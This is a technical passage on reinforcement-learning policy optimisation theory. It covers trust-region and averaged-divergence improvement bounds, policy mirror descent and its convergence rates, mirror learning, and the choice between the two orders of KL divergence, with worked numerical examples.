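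For this old policy, the KL version permits no update. KL(π‖π') is −ln(1 − q), which grows like q for small q, not like q². Even with the ½ from Pinsker's inequality, the penalty is about 22q, which always exceeds the predicted gain of 2q. KL(π'‖π) is infinite for any positive q. These problems arise because the old policy gives one action a probability of exactly zero, which the usual output layer of a neural network never does.

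### Averaging the divergence over states

The largest TV over all states is hard to work with. If the state space is large or unknown, nobody can compute it, and a single state in which the policy has changed a lot makes the penalty enormous. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, replaced it with an average over the states that the old policy visits. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the same result:

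J(π') ≥ L_π(π') − 2γε'/(1 − γ)² × the average of TV(π(·|s), π'(·|s)), with s drawn from d_π,

where ε' = maxₛ |Σₐ π'(a|s) A_π(s, a)|.

The proof is the same as for safe policy iteration in the previous section, with 2ε' in place of the span. It again relies on the bound on visitation shift, which is γ/(1 − γ) times the average TV between the policies.

Achiam proves the bound on visitation shift with transition matrices, but coupling a run of the old policy with a run of the new one also works. The two runs are in the same state until they first choose different actions, so the probability that this first happens at step k is at most the average TV over the old policy's states at step k. The runs can be in different states at step t only if they chose different actions at some earlier step. Summing these probabilities over all earlier steps, and then over t with the discount weights, gives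 the factor γ/(1 − γ).

For the robot's small step, ε' = 0.08 and the average TV is 0.01, so the penalty is 0.14 and the guaranteed gain is 0.66. This matches the bound for mixtures but holds for any two policies. Since ε' is at most 2M times the largest TV, and the average TV is at most the largest, the new bound also implies the bound of Schulman and colleagues.

To write the bound in terms of KL, Achiam and colleagues replace the average TV with the square root of half the average KL(π'‖π). The square root is needed because the average TV appears in the bound only to the first power.

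ε' is still the maximum over *all* states of the absolute value of the new policy's expected advantage. If that maximum occurs in a state that the old policy never reaches, it cannot be found from the old policy's data. This happens in the two-choice task, where the 11 comes from the state after a first 1.

A lower bound cannot hold in general if its penalty is only proportional to the square of the average TV. Suppose a new policy in the two-choice task chooses 1 at the first step with probability q, then always repeats its first choice. Among the states that the old policy visits, the two policies differ only at the first step, where the TV is q. The surrogate gain is q but the true return is −10q, so the error is 11q. This error is proportional to the average TV, not to its square, however small q is. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues,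 2025) makes the related point that a small average KL does not limit the maximum KL. If a state with a KL of 1 occurs with probability p and nothing changes elsewhere, the average is p, but the maximum stays at 1 however small p is.

Because ε' depends on the new policy, an algorithm has to recompute it for every candidate. Achiam avoids this by replacing ε' with the constant M, which keeps the guarantee but makes the penalty proportional to the first power of TV. For γ above ½, the resulting update cannot change the policy in any state that the old policy visits. In each state the expected advantage is at most 2M times the TV, so the predicted gain is at most 2M/(1 − γ) times the average TV. The penalty is 2γM/(1 − γ)² times the same average, which is γ/(1 − γ) times the maximum gain, or 9 times when γ = 0.9. The gain minus the penalty is therefore at most zero, and it equals zero only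 if the policy stays the same in the visited states. The version with the square root of KL has the same problem if M replaces ε'.

Achiam's paper has no experiments. It suggests a heuristic value for ε' as an alternative to a worst-case one, at the risk of a worse policy. Replacing ε' with 2M times the largest TV keeps the guarantee and still lets the policy change. The penalty is then the product of the largest and the average TV, which is quadratic again but also depends on the maximum over states again.

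The theorem also holds with any function f of the state in place of V_π. The advantage then becomes r + γf(next state) − f(state), averaged over the next state. If f is the new policy's value function, ε' is zero and the bound is exact. Achiam concludes that the size of the penalty reflects the mismatch between f and the new policy's values. Nobody knows those values before the update, so this explains the penalty more than it helps remove it.

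### Bounds that survive as γ approaches 1

All of these penalties contain 1/(1 − γ)². Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this factor by 100, and M may grow too. In *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, Zhang and Ross (2021) prove that the 2015 and 2017 bounds both go to minus infinity as γ approaches 1, even after returns are rescaled by 1 − γ. The bounds therefore become uninformative even though the problem remains well defined, since the rescaled returns converge to the average reward per step. This matters in practice because experiments with these methods typically use a γ of 0.99 or 0.995, as Dai and Gluzman (2021) point out in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*.

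Zhang and Ross derive a bound for the average reward directly. They assume that under every policy the process can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from the worst case, in which one disagreement separates the two runs forever. If the influence of earlier states tends to fade, so does the effect of a disagreement. Zhang and Ross use Kemeny's constant κ to measure how quickly this happens. For a given policy, κ is the average number of steps needed to reach a state drawn from the policy's long-run distribution. In their bound, the TV between the long-run distributions of the two policies is at most κ − 1 times the average TV between their actions, where κ is its largest value over all policies.

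Dai and Gluzman cover discounted and average rewards with one formula. They remove one of the two factors of 1/(1 − γ) by rescaling the returns and replace the other with an ergodicity coefficient. This coefficient measures how long a difference between two state distributions persists under the new policy, by summing what remains of it at each later step. It is never larger than 1/(1 − γ), and it stays finite as γ approaches 1 if the process mixes.

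In the robot's small step, a difference between near and far shrinks by 1% per step because the new policy walks with probability 0.01. The coefficient is therefore 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = 9.17, compared with 10 for the general bound, and it limits the shift in visits to 8.3%, which is exactly the true shift. The gain over the general bound is much larger when the process mixes quickly. If the next state does not depend on the current one, the coefficient is 1 for every γ, while 1/(1 − γ) is 100 at γ = 0.99. If such a process has n states, Kemeny's constant is n, so Zhang and Ross's multiplier is at least n − 1.

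Dai and Gluzman prove that no smaller coefficient of this kind works for all changes to the policy. But computing their coefficient requires the new policy's transition matrix, which is rarely available. Their bound also still contains ε', which includes a maximum over states. *ACPO* (2023) extends the average-reward approach to problems with constraints, such as a limit on costs, but its updates improve the policy only "almost-monotonically".

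Shi, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Value Enhancement of Reinforcement Learning via Efficient and Robust Trust Region Optimization*, remove the maximum by assuming that every state has at least some minimum probability of being the starting state. The error is then at most a constant times the square of the average TV. The assumption excludes the counterexample above, since the old policy now visits every state. Each state's visit frequency is at least 1 − γ times its starting probability, so the largest TV is at most the average TV divided by the product of 1 − γ and the smallest starting probability. With n states, the smallest starting probability is at most 1/n, so a constant derived this way grows at least in proportion to n. This may be acceptable for a small problem, but a language model has more possible states than any data set could cover.

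Language models are also usually trained without discounting, on answers of limited length, so the number of tokens takes the place of 1/(1 − γ). A later section covers the bounds that Qi et al. and Li et al. derive for that setting.

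## Mirror-descent updates with exact values

The trust-region bound includes a penalty because nobody knows how often the new policy will visit each state. But as the first section showed, the visit frequencies don't matter if the new policy's expected advantage is non-negative in every state. The greedy policy of policy iteration meets this condition, and so does any mixture of it with the old policy. So does a policy that maximises Q minus a divergence penalty in each state. If the Q-values are exact and we can choose the action probabilities in each state freely, this update never lowers the value of any state, whether the penalty is strong or weak.

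The update picks a distribution over actions separately for each state s:

π'(·|s) = the p that maximises Σₐ p(a) Q_π(s, a) − (1/η) D(p, π(·|s)),

where D is a divergence and η > 0 is the step size. A small η means a heavy penalty, so the policy barely moves. As η grows, the update approaches the greedy step.

### Bregman divergences and the form of the update

D is usually a Bregman divergence, which comes from a strictly convex function h, called the mirror map:

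D(p, q) = h(p) − h(q) − ∇h(q) · (p − q).

D is the height of h at p above its tangent at q. Because h is strictly convex, it lies above this tangent everywhere except at q, so D is never negative and is zero only when p = q. D is half the squared Euclidean distance when h is half the sum of the squared probabilities, and it is KL(p‖q) when h(p) = Σₐ p(a) ln p(a).

Since p is the new policy, the KL version penalises KL(π'‖π). Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, point out that the trust-region algorithms TRPO and PPO use the opposite order, KL(π‖π').

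The KL version has an explicit solution. With a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to 1, setting the derivative with respect to p(a) to zero gives

Q_π(s, a) − (1/η)[ln(p(a)/π(a|s)) + 1] − λ = 0,

and therefore

π'(a|s) = π(a|s) exp(ηQ_π(s, a)) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ_b π(b|s) exp(ηQ_π(s, b)).

Adding the same constant to every Q-value in a state does not change the updated policy, so advantages can replace Q-values in the update. An action with zero probability still has zero probability after every later update.

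The name comes from mirror descent, an optimisation method that replaces the squared distance in gradient descent with a Bregman divergence. The derivative of J with respect to π(a|s) is d_π(s) Q_π(s, a)/(1 − γ), so a plain gradient step hardly changes the policy in states the policy rarely visits. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, weights the divergence in each state by d_π(s)/(1 − γ). This factor then cancels, leaving the update above, which does not depend on the distribution of starting states.

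With KL, the update is the natural policy gradient for a policy that stores a separate score for every action in every state. The natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001, measures the size of a step by the change in the action probabilities instead of the change in the parameters. With the squared distance, the update is projected Q-ascent, which adds ηQ to the probabilities and then moves to the nearest valid distribution.

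### Why no state loses value

Abdolmaleki and colleagues prove the improvement with a Bellman operator. This operator takes any function V of the state and returns the expected result of acting once and then collecting V. Their version also charges the penalty:

(TV)(s) = Σₐ π'(a|s) [r(s, a) + γ × the average of V(next state)] − (1/η) KL(π'(·|s)‖π(·|s)).

The proof has four steps.

1. Staying put costs nothing. If π' were equal to π, the penalty would be zero and TV_π would equal V_π. The update chooses the best distribution in each state, and the old one is among the options, so TV_π ≥ V_π in every state.
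2. The operator is monotone: raising V in some states cannot lower TV anywhere, because the values of next states enter with non-negative weights. Applying T to both sides of step 1 gives T(TV_π) ≥ TV_π ≥ V_π, and we can repeat this as often as we like.
3. Each application adds one more step of the new policy before the old one takes over. Discounting makes the old policy's share vanish, so in the limit we get the penalised value of π', meaning its expected discounted rewards minus the penalties in all the states it visits. This is still at least V_π.
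4. The penalties are never negative, so leaving them out cannot lower the value.

In every state, therefore,

V_π'(s) ≥ penalised value of π' from s ≥ V_π(s).

No step of the proof limits η. The proof uses only the facts that the penalty is never negative and that it is zero when the policy stays the same.

Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent*, sketch a version of the proof that doesn't use the penalised value. Step 1 implies that Σₐ π'(a|s) Q_π(s, a) ≥ V_π(s). Writing Q_π as the reward plus γV_π at the next state, and applying the same inequality there, replaces π with π' one step at a time. Repeating this gives V_π'(s) ≥ V_π(s). The performance difference lemma gives the same result more directly, since the inequality means that the new policy's expected advantage is non-negative.

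### How large the improvement is

For Bregman divergences we can say more about the one-step gain, Σₐ π'(a|s) A_π(s, a). The tool is the three-point lemma, which compares π' with the old policy and any third distribution p. In the notation used here, Xiao's version is

η Σₐ (π'(a|s) − p(a)) Q_π(s, a) ≥ D(π', π) + D(p, π') − D(p, π).

To prove it, note that moving from the maximiser π' towards p cannot raise the penalised objective, so

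[ηQ_π − ∇h(π') + ∇h(π)] · (p − π') ≤ 0.

Expanding the three divergences from their definition shows that [∇h(π') − ∇h(π)] · (p − π') equals D(p, π) − D(p, π') − D(π', π), and rearranging gives the lemma. The full statement also requires h to be smooth inside its domain and infinitely steep at any boundary. Both mirror maps above meet these conditions.

Setting p = π shows that η times the one-step gain is at least D(π', π) + D(π, π'). With KL this is an equality. Taking logarithms of the update gives

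ln(π'(a|s)/π(a|s)) = ηQ_π(s, a) − ln Z(s).

Average both sides under π', then under π, and subtract. The term ln Z(s) cancels, and

η × Σₐ π'(a|s) A_π(s, a) = KL(π'‖π) + KL(π‖π').

As a check, take one state and two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. The old policy chooses the first action with probability 0.1, and η = 1. The new probability is 0.1e/(0.1e + 0.9) = 0.232, so the gain is 0.132. The two divergences are KL(π'‖π) = 0.073 and KL(π‖π') = 0.059, which add up to the gain of 0.132.

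With the squared distance, the same step moves the probability from 0.1 to 0.6. The gain of 0.5 again equals the sum of the two divergences, 0.25 each. With η = 4, the update would move the probability past 1, so the projection sets it to 1. Then η times the gain is 3.6 but the divergences add up to 1.62, which is why the general lemma is an inequality.

Inserting the KL identity into the performance difference lemma gives an exact formula for the change in return:

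J(π') − J(π) = 1/(η(1 − γ)) × the average of KL(π'‖π) + KL(π‖π'), with s drawn from d_π'.

The gain here is a sum of divergence terms, whereas the trust-region bound subtracts divergence as a penalty. The formula applies only to policies that this update produces, so it doesn't imply that large policy changes are good in general.

### Why the step size has no limit

The fruit-picking robot shows how different the two guarantees are. Its original policy gives walking a probability of zero, so the KL update could never raise it. Suppose instead that the old policy is the slightly changed one from the first section, which walks with probability 0.01 in the near orchard and idles with probability 0.01 in the far one. This policy's return is 10.72, and the best possible return is 18.

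| Step size η | New probability of walking | Actual change in return | Change guaranteed by the trust-region bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020 | +0.63 | at least +0.41 |
| 1 | 0.930 | +7.20 | at least −2,101 |
| 10 | 1.000 | +7.28 | at least −2,441 |

The trust-region bound is informative for the small step but useless for the larger ones, because it must hold for every policy at that distance from the previous one, including those that walk and then idle.

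Large steps are risky in ordinary gradient methods because the gradient describes the objective only near the current point. Q_π(s, a), by contrast, is the exact return from taking action a in state s and then following π, however much the probability of a changes. The Q-values don't account for the policy also changing in later states, but the update is an improvement there too, so these changes cannot lower the return. Neither can a shift in how often each state is visited, because it only changes the weights in an average of non-negative gains.

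The argument treats each state separately, so η may differ between states. It therefore also covers plain projected gradient ascent on the action probabilities, which is the squared-distance update with a step size proportional to d_π(s). Xiao's convergence theorem for that method uses a step size of (1 − γ)³/(2γ × number of actions), or about 0.0003 for γ = 0.9 and two actions. The proof of the convergence rate relies on this limit, but improvement does not.

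Mirror descent does not have this property in general. *Mirror Descent for Deterministic Optimal Control* (Feng and Lu, 2026) applies it to a schedule that fixes an action for each moment in advance, and its proof that the cost falls covers only sufficiently small steps. The update evaluates each action along the old path, but changing the early actions changes the path, and the later actions may be wrong for the new one. A policy avoids this problem because it specifies an action for every state the new path could reach.

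### How quickly the policies approach the optimum

An update that never lowers the value could still make negligible progress. Xiao rules this out for any constant step size. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap between the optimal return and the return after k updates is at most

1/(k + 1) × [D₀/(η(1 − γ)) + 1/(1 − γ)²],

where D₀ is the divergence of an optimal policy from the initial one, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. The proof applies the three-point lemma with p equal to the optimal policy. When the value gap is large, either the divergence from the optimal policy falls or the values rise considerably, and neither can continue indefinitely. This limits the average gap over all updates so far. Since no update lowers the value, the latest policy is also the best, so its gap is no larger than the average.

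With the KL divergence and a uniform initial policy, D₀ is at most the logarithm of the number of actions. If η is at least (1 − γ)D₀, the bound simplifies to 2/((k + 1)(1 − γ)²). With γ = 0.9, about 2,000 updates are enough for an accuracy of 0.1, regardless of the number of states.

Larger steps give faster convergence. If the step size grows by a factor of 1/γ per update, each update multiplies Xiao's bound on the gap by 1 − (1 − γ)/C, where C is the largest ratio, across states, of an optimal policy's visit frequency to the starting probability. With 1,000 equally likely starting states, C could be close to 1,000, and for γ = 0.9 the bound would then shrink by only 0.01% per update.

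Johnson and colleagues remove this dependence by adapting the step size to the current policy. Let G be the largest divergence, in any state, of the greedy policy from the current one (if several policies are greedy, the closest one counts). They choose η ≥ G/c, where c is a tolerance that shrinks over time. By the three-point lemma, the new policy's one-step result is then within c of the greedy policy's, so

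largest gap after the update ≤ γ × largest gap before it + c.

If c shrinks in proportion to γ²ᵏ, the gap in every state falls like γᵏ, the rate known for policy iteration. With γ = 0.9, reducing the gap tenfold takes about 22 updates.

No mirror map or step size can improve on this rate in the worst case. Johnson and colleagues prove this with a chain of states whose left end gives a reward of 1 forever. In every other state, the agent can move left for no reward or take a side exit that gives a smaller reward forever. Moving left is always optimal, but the rewards make it look slightly worse than exiting as long as the policy in the next state to the left mostly exits. The correct choice therefore spreads along the chain by at most one state per update. With n states to correct and 2n + 1 states in total, the largest gap after k updates is at least ½γᵏ times the initial gap, for every k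 below n. The bound cannot hold for all k, because policy iteration solves any finite problem exactly after finitely many rounds. The lower bound applies to policy iteration too, so the penalty does not cause the slow convergence.

They also show that the step size has to adapt when the divergence is KL. On a similar chain, reaching the γᵏ rate requires at least n updates with a step size of KL(greedy‖π)/(2γᵏ) or more. If the greedy action has probability x, this divergence is ln(1/x), so a policy that gives the best action a tiny probability needs a very large step. In simulations with 51 states and γ = 0.99, they gave the best action an initial probability as low as 10⁻⁵⁰. Lowering this probability slowed the early progress of Xiao's schedule with an initial step size of 1, but did not affect the adaptive schedule. When the initial probability was 0.1 or 10⁻¹⁰, Xiao's schedule was faster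 in later updates, and using the larger of the two step sizes at each update worked better than either schedule alone.

### Looking further ahead

The lower bound covers methods that raise the probability of the action with the highest Q, and planning several steps ahead avoids it. Protopapas and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead*, replace Q_π with the return from acting optimally for the next few steps and then following π. With a planning depth of m and suitably large steps, the gap falls like γᵐᵏ, but each update takes more computation. Chelu and Precup (2024), in *Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent*, obtain the corresponding rate for one extra step, γ²ᵏ.

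Small steps can still lower the return, however, when the update uses lookahead values. In the example of two binary choices from the section on mixtures, the reward is 0 for 00, −1 for 01 or 10, and 10 for 11. The old policy chooses 1 with probability 0.001 in every state, and its return is −0.0020. A planner that looks two steps ahead values an initial 1 at 10, because it assumes that another 1 will follow. With η = 0.2, the KL update raises the probability of an initial 1 to 0.0073, but the probability of following it with another 1 rises only to 0.0090. The return falls to −0.0074. Efroni and colleagues found the same problem for mixtures. The improvement proof requires the old policy's Q-values, because only these average to exactly V_π under that policy.

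### Convergence of the policy itself

Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, prove that the policies converge to a single optimal policy for any constant step size, if the mirror map applies one function ψ to each action probability and sums the results, and ψ meets standard smoothness conditions. Convergence of the values alone does not guarantee this, because the policy could keep shifting probability among equally good actions. The mirror map also determines how the policies approach their limit.

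| Mirror map, ψ(x) | How the policies reach the limit |
|---|---|
| Squared norm, x²/2 | Exactly, after finitely many updates |
| Negative entropy (KL), x ln x − x | Exponentially, at a rate close to exp(−ηΔk) |
| Tsallis entropy with q = ½, −2√x | Values like 1/k²; policies like 1/k² where one action is best, at least like 1/k elsewhere |
| Hellinger, −√(1 − x²) | After finitely many updates if every state has several optimal actions; otherwise only in the limit |

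Δ is the smallest difference in value between the optimal actions and the best suboptimal action, across states that have a suboptimal action. Near the optimum, each update lowers ψ'(x), the slope of ψ at a suboptimal action's probability x, by roughly ηΔ or more relative to the slope at an optimal action's probability. The squared norm has a finite slope at x = 0, so a suboptimal action's probability reaches zero after finitely many updates. With negative entropy, the slope goes to minus infinity as x approaches zero, so the probability keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

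In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0, projected Q-ascent with η = 1 raises the probability of the better action from 0.1 to 0.6 and then to 1, where it stays. The KL update reaches only 0.45 after two steps, and after ten the worse action still has a probability of 0.0004. This is consistent with Johnson and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of mirror map hardly matters, because they let the step size adapt to the divergence.

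### Where the conditions fail

The assumption that we can choose the probabilities in each state freely fails for a neural network, because one set of parameters determines the policy in every state. A change that helps in one state can therefore do harm in another. Chelu and Precup describe the usual adaptation, which maximises the penalised objective on average over the states that the old policy visits. This average can rise even if the policy gets worse in some states, and the new policy may visit those states more often.

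The two-choice task from the previous section, where the reward is 0 for 00, 1 for 01 or 10, and −10 for 11, shows the effect. Suppose the old policy chooses 1 with probability 0.05 in every state, for a return of 0.07, and let η = 5. If the policy can treat the states separately, the KL update raises the probability of an initial 1 to 0.28 and of a 1 after a 0 to 0.89, and cuts the probability of a 1 after a 1 to almost zero. The return rises to 0.92. If one parameter sets the probability in all three states, the averaged objective chooses 0.28 everywhere, and the return falls to −0.38. The dangerous state after an initial 1 had little weight in the average because the old policy reached it in only 5% of runs, but the new policy reaches it in 28%. With the shared parameter, any η above about 2.3 lowers the return, so the step size is again limited.

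Abdolmaleki and colleagues' algorithm, MPO, first computes improved action probabilities for sampled states and then trains a network to imitate them. The first stage fixes a limit on the average KL(π'‖π) and solves for the η that meets it. With exact values this is harmless, since every η is safe. The guarantee is weaker in the second stage. They prove only that sufficiently small gradient steps do not lower the penalised value of the policy that the network imitates, which can be higher than the value of the network's own policy. In their experiments, also limiting the KL divergence in the second stage made training much more stable.

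If some states never receive an update, the improvement proof still holds as long as the policy in those states stays exactly the same, because its expected advantage there is zero. But the convergence results no longer apply. Suppose the robot always picks in the near orchard, its old policy would idle in the far orchard, and the algorithm updates only the states that the robot visits. Walking to the far orchard then looks worthless, so the robot stays in the near one, with a return of 10 instead of 18. With a network, training on visited states also changes the policy in unvisited ones.

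The last condition is that the Q-values are exact. With estimates, the update may favour an action whose true value is below the old policy's average, and a later section covers how much value the policy can lose as a result.

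## Which divergence the penalty must measure

The improvement proof for mirror-descent updates uses only the facts that the penalty is never negative and that it is zero when the policy stays the same. Many functions have these properties, including some that are not divergences. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022) built a general theory on these properties in *Mirror Learning* and applied it to several widely used algorithms.

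### Mirror learning

Kuba and colleagues call the penalty a drift. For an old policy π and a state s, the drift D_π(π'|s) has to meet two conditions:

- It is never negative, and it is zero at π' = π.
- Its slope at π' = π is zero in every direction.

It doesn't have to be convex, or differentiable anywhere else. The new policy maximises

the average of A_π(s, a), with s drawn from β and a from π'(·|s), minus the average of D_π(π'|s), with s drawn from ν.

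Here β and ν are distributions over states, and β must give every state a positive probability. The maximisation may cover all policies or only a neighbourhood of π that includes every policy within some small distance of π.

To prove improvement, write the objective as an average over β of

g(s) − (ν(s)/β(s)) D_π(π'|s),

where g(s) is again the new policy's expected advantage in state s. This quantity is zero for the old policy. If it were negative in some state, we could restore the old policy in that state alone. The average would then rise, so π' could not have been the maximiser. Therefore g(s) is at least the weighted drift, which is at least zero, and by the performance difference lemma the value does not fall in any state.

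The argument relies on ν staying the same when one state is restored. But Kuba and colleagues also let ν depend on π', and they treat the trust-region bound as a case where ν puts all its weight on the state with the largest KL. The state-by-state inequality can then fail. Suppose the old policy visits three states equally often and faces the same choice in each. For small steps, the best update gains about twice the penalty, but if the whole penalty is assigned to one state with weight 1/3, the inequality at that state requires a gain of three times the penalty. The update is still safe, because restoring a state with a negative g(s) raises the surrogate and cannot raise the largest KL.

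The zero-slope condition plays no part in improvement. Its purpose is to ensure that the values converge to the optimum:

1. The values never fall and are bounded, so they converge.
2. By continuity, applying the update to any limit of the policies returns the same policy.
3. Suppose some action had a positive advantage under that limiting policy. Moving a small probability towards it would raise the expected advantage in proportion to the step, while the drift would rise more slowly because its slope is zero. The update would therefore move, which contradicts step 2.
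4. No action has a positive advantage, so the limiting policy is optimal.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. It also fails for some KL penalties that Kuba and colleagues list as valid drifts. Suppose there is one state, the old policy always takes an action with reward 0, and another action has reward 1. Moving probability q to the better action raises the expected reward by q, but KL(π‖π') is −ln(1 − q), which has a slope of 1 at q = 0. If the penalty coefficient is 1 or more, the policy never changes. KL has zero slope only at policies that give every action some probability.

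Subject to this restriction, the following methods fit the template:

| Method | Drift | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration | None | All policies |
| Trust-region bound | Largest KL(π‖π'), times a constant | All policies |
| TRPO | None | Policies with a small average KL(π‖π') |
| PPO | Cancels the benefit of moving probability ratios past set limits | All policies |
| Mirror descent policy optimisation | KL(π'‖π), times a constant | All policies |

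One version of PPO has a KL penalty and rescales its coefficient after each update. Kuba and colleagues attribute its poor results to this rescaling, which makes the drift discontinuous. But only the convergence proof uses continuity, so with exact values each update would still improve the policy, whatever the current coefficient.

### What the guarantee depends on

A drift of zero meets both conditions, so the guarantee also covers updates with no penalty. The guarantee comes from exact advantages, a positive weight on every state, and the freedom to change the policy in one state without changing it in the others.

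Kuba and colleagues describe their averaged objective as robust to large state spaces and parameterised policies, but the proof restores the old policy in a single state, which a neural network's shared parameters generally don't allow. In the task with one shared probability q, the return fell both without a penalty and with a KL penalty.

The weights can also fail, because TRPO and PPO sample states from the old policy, so β(s) is zero in every state that policy never visits. This is why the robot that walks to the far orchard and idles there got the same surrogate score in the first section as the best policy.

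Exact maximisation matters as well, because a few gradient steps may raise the average objective at the expense of a rare state.

Kuba and colleagues tested the theory on a one-step game, a row of five states and a five-by-five grid, with four drifts: KL, squared TV, squared Euclidean distance and zero. The return rose monotonically to the optimum in every case. The starting and sampling distributions were uniform, so every state had positive weight. They ran each algorithm with one random seed. These experiments confirm the theorem where its conditions hold, but provide little evidence about large networks.

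Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, showed that the conditions leave a wide choice of drift. Their drift was a neural network whose inputs were functions of the probability ratio and the advantage. All the inputs are zero at a ratio of 1, the network has no constant terms, and its last step subtracts 10⁻⁶ and replaces negative results with zero. Any setting of its weights therefore gives a valid drift. They trained the weights to maximise the return that an agent using the drift reached by the end of its own training on simulated control tasks. The resulting algorithm outperformed PPO, including on tasks it had not been trained on.

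Policy iteration without a penalty has the same theoretical guarantee as TRPO and PPO, and drifts that share this guarantee perform differently. This makes it hard to accept Kuba and colleagues' suggestion that the success of TRPO and PPO is a direct result of their theoretical properties.

### The two orders of KL

KL(π'‖π) is infinite if the new policy takes an action that the old one never takes. Dropping an action is much cheaper: if the old policy takes it with probability p, removing it and rescaling the others costs only −ln(1 − p). KL(π‖π') reverses this. It is infinite if the new policy drops an action entirely, but adding a new action with probability q costs −ln(1 − q). With two actions, the same change in opposite directions shows the difference:

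| Probability of the second action | TV | KL(π'‖π) | KL(π‖π') |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.001 to 0.5 | 0.499 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| From 0.5 to 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.69 | 2.76 |

A penalty on KL(π'‖π) therefore lets a policy narrow its behaviour at a small divergence, while a penalty on KL(π‖π') makes it keep some probability on every action it used to take. Either order works for guaranteed improvement, since both are non-negative and the trust-region bound holds for both. Kuba and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which PPO with a fixed KL penalty performed well with either order.

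### Imitating a target policy

The order matters more when a network imitates a target policy, as in algorithms that first compute improved action probabilities and then fit a network to them. Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, studied this for the target

B(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Z(s),

where the temperature τ controls how random the target is. They call KL(π'‖B) the reverse KL and KL(B‖π') the forward KL. B is not the old policy, so their results don't determine which order to use for a penalty on moving away from it.

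Their return includes a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), at each step. If Q also includes the later bonuses, then for any distribution p over actions,

−τ KL(p‖B) = Σₐ p(a) [Q(s, a) − τ ln p(a)] − τ ln Z(s).

The sum is the return from acting once according to p, with its entropy bonus, and then following the old policy. Since ln Z(s) is the same for both policies, the performance difference lemma gives

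change in return = τ/(1 − γ) × the average of KL(π‖B) − KL(π'‖B), with s drawn from d_π'.

An update therefore improves the policy if and only if it reduces the reverse KL on average over the new policy's states, so reducing it in every state is sufficient.

The same algebra applies to the mirror-descent target, which is proportional to π(a|s) exp(ηQ_π(s, a)). For a new policy π′, the penalised objective equals a constant minus 1/η times KL(π′ ‖ target). A network that doesn't match the target exactly still cannot lower the value if KL(π′ ‖ target) ≤ KL(π ‖ target) in every state.

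The new policy's state frequencies are unknown before the update. Chan and colleagues also prove a bound that uses the old policy's state frequencies instead, which holds when KL(π'‖π) is at most α in every state. The bound subtracts 4√2 V_max √α from the average gain per step, where V_max is a bound on the values. Without the entropy bonus, the expected advantage is at most √2 V_max √α, a quarter of the amount subtracted, so the bound can never confirm an improvement.

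The forward KL has no comparable guarantee. Chan and colleagues give a counterexample with one state and two actions, which have rewards of 1 and −1. The old policy almost always takes the good action, but the target gives the bad one a fixed positive probability. The forward KL then becomes arbitrarily large as the old policy's probability of the bad action shrinks. With τ = 1, the target takes the bad action with probability 0.119, and even a uniform policy can have the lower forward KL:

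| Policy | Probability of bad action | Reward per step | Reward plus entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.001 | 0.998 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.121 |
| New | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.328 | 0.434 |

If the network can represent the target policy, minimising the forward KL completely produces that policy, which improves on the previous one. Chan and colleagues looked for a smaller reduction in the forward KL that would still guarantee improvement. In simulations with five actions, their sufficient condition often required nearly the maximum reduction.

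If the network cannot represent the target, the two orders produce different policies. Suppose the target has two peaks and the policy can have only one. Minimising the forward KL spreads the policy over both peaks and the poor actions between them, while minimising the reverse KL usually selects one peak, possibly the lower one. In small problems with continuous actions, the forward KL produced more exploration but sometimes a worse final policy. Chan and colleagues found no significant difference with discrete actions or on a set of standard benchmarks, so cases like the counterexample may be rare in practice. They suspect that the action values in those benchmarks mostly have a single peak.

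### KL near a deterministic policy

The proof of the trust-region bound produces a penalty on TV², which Pinsker's inequality then replaces with KL/2. How much this loses depends on the old policy. Suppose it takes one of two actions with probability p, and the update changes p by a much smaller amount q. Then TV² = q², while in either order

KL/2 ≈ q² / (4p(1 − p)).

| Old probability p | KL/2 divided by TV² |
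|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 250 |

The predicted gain is proportional to q and the penalty is proportional to q², so multiplying the penalty coefficient by 25 divides both the best step size and its guaranteed gain by 25.

If the old policy is deterministic, half of KL(π‖π') is 50 times TV² at q = 0.01, and the ratio grows without limit as q shrinks. This is why the KL form of the bound permitted no step in the shared-q task.

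Li and colleagues note that, for language models, Pinsker's inequality is tight when two distributions differ evenly across the vocabulary and loose when they differ on only a few tokens. They therefore derive bounds in both TV and KL.

### Why the average is not enough

Algorithms usually limit the average divergence over the states the old policy visits, because they can estimate it from samples. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls TRPO's use of this average a heuristic. But the average can be arbitrarily small even when the policy changes completely in a rare state.

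Suppose the fruit-picking robot's new policy walks with probability q in the near orchard and always idles in the far one. The old policy never visits the far orchard, so the average TV is q, but the largest TV is 1. With q = 0.01, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.80, but the return falls by 0.92. For small q, the error is about 180q, which is again proportional to the average TV and not to its square.

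The bound of Achiam and colleagues accounts for such cases through the factor ε', a maximum over all states. Here ε' = 2, reached by idling in the far orchard, so the penalty is 3.60 and the bound guarantees that the return falls by no more than 2.80.

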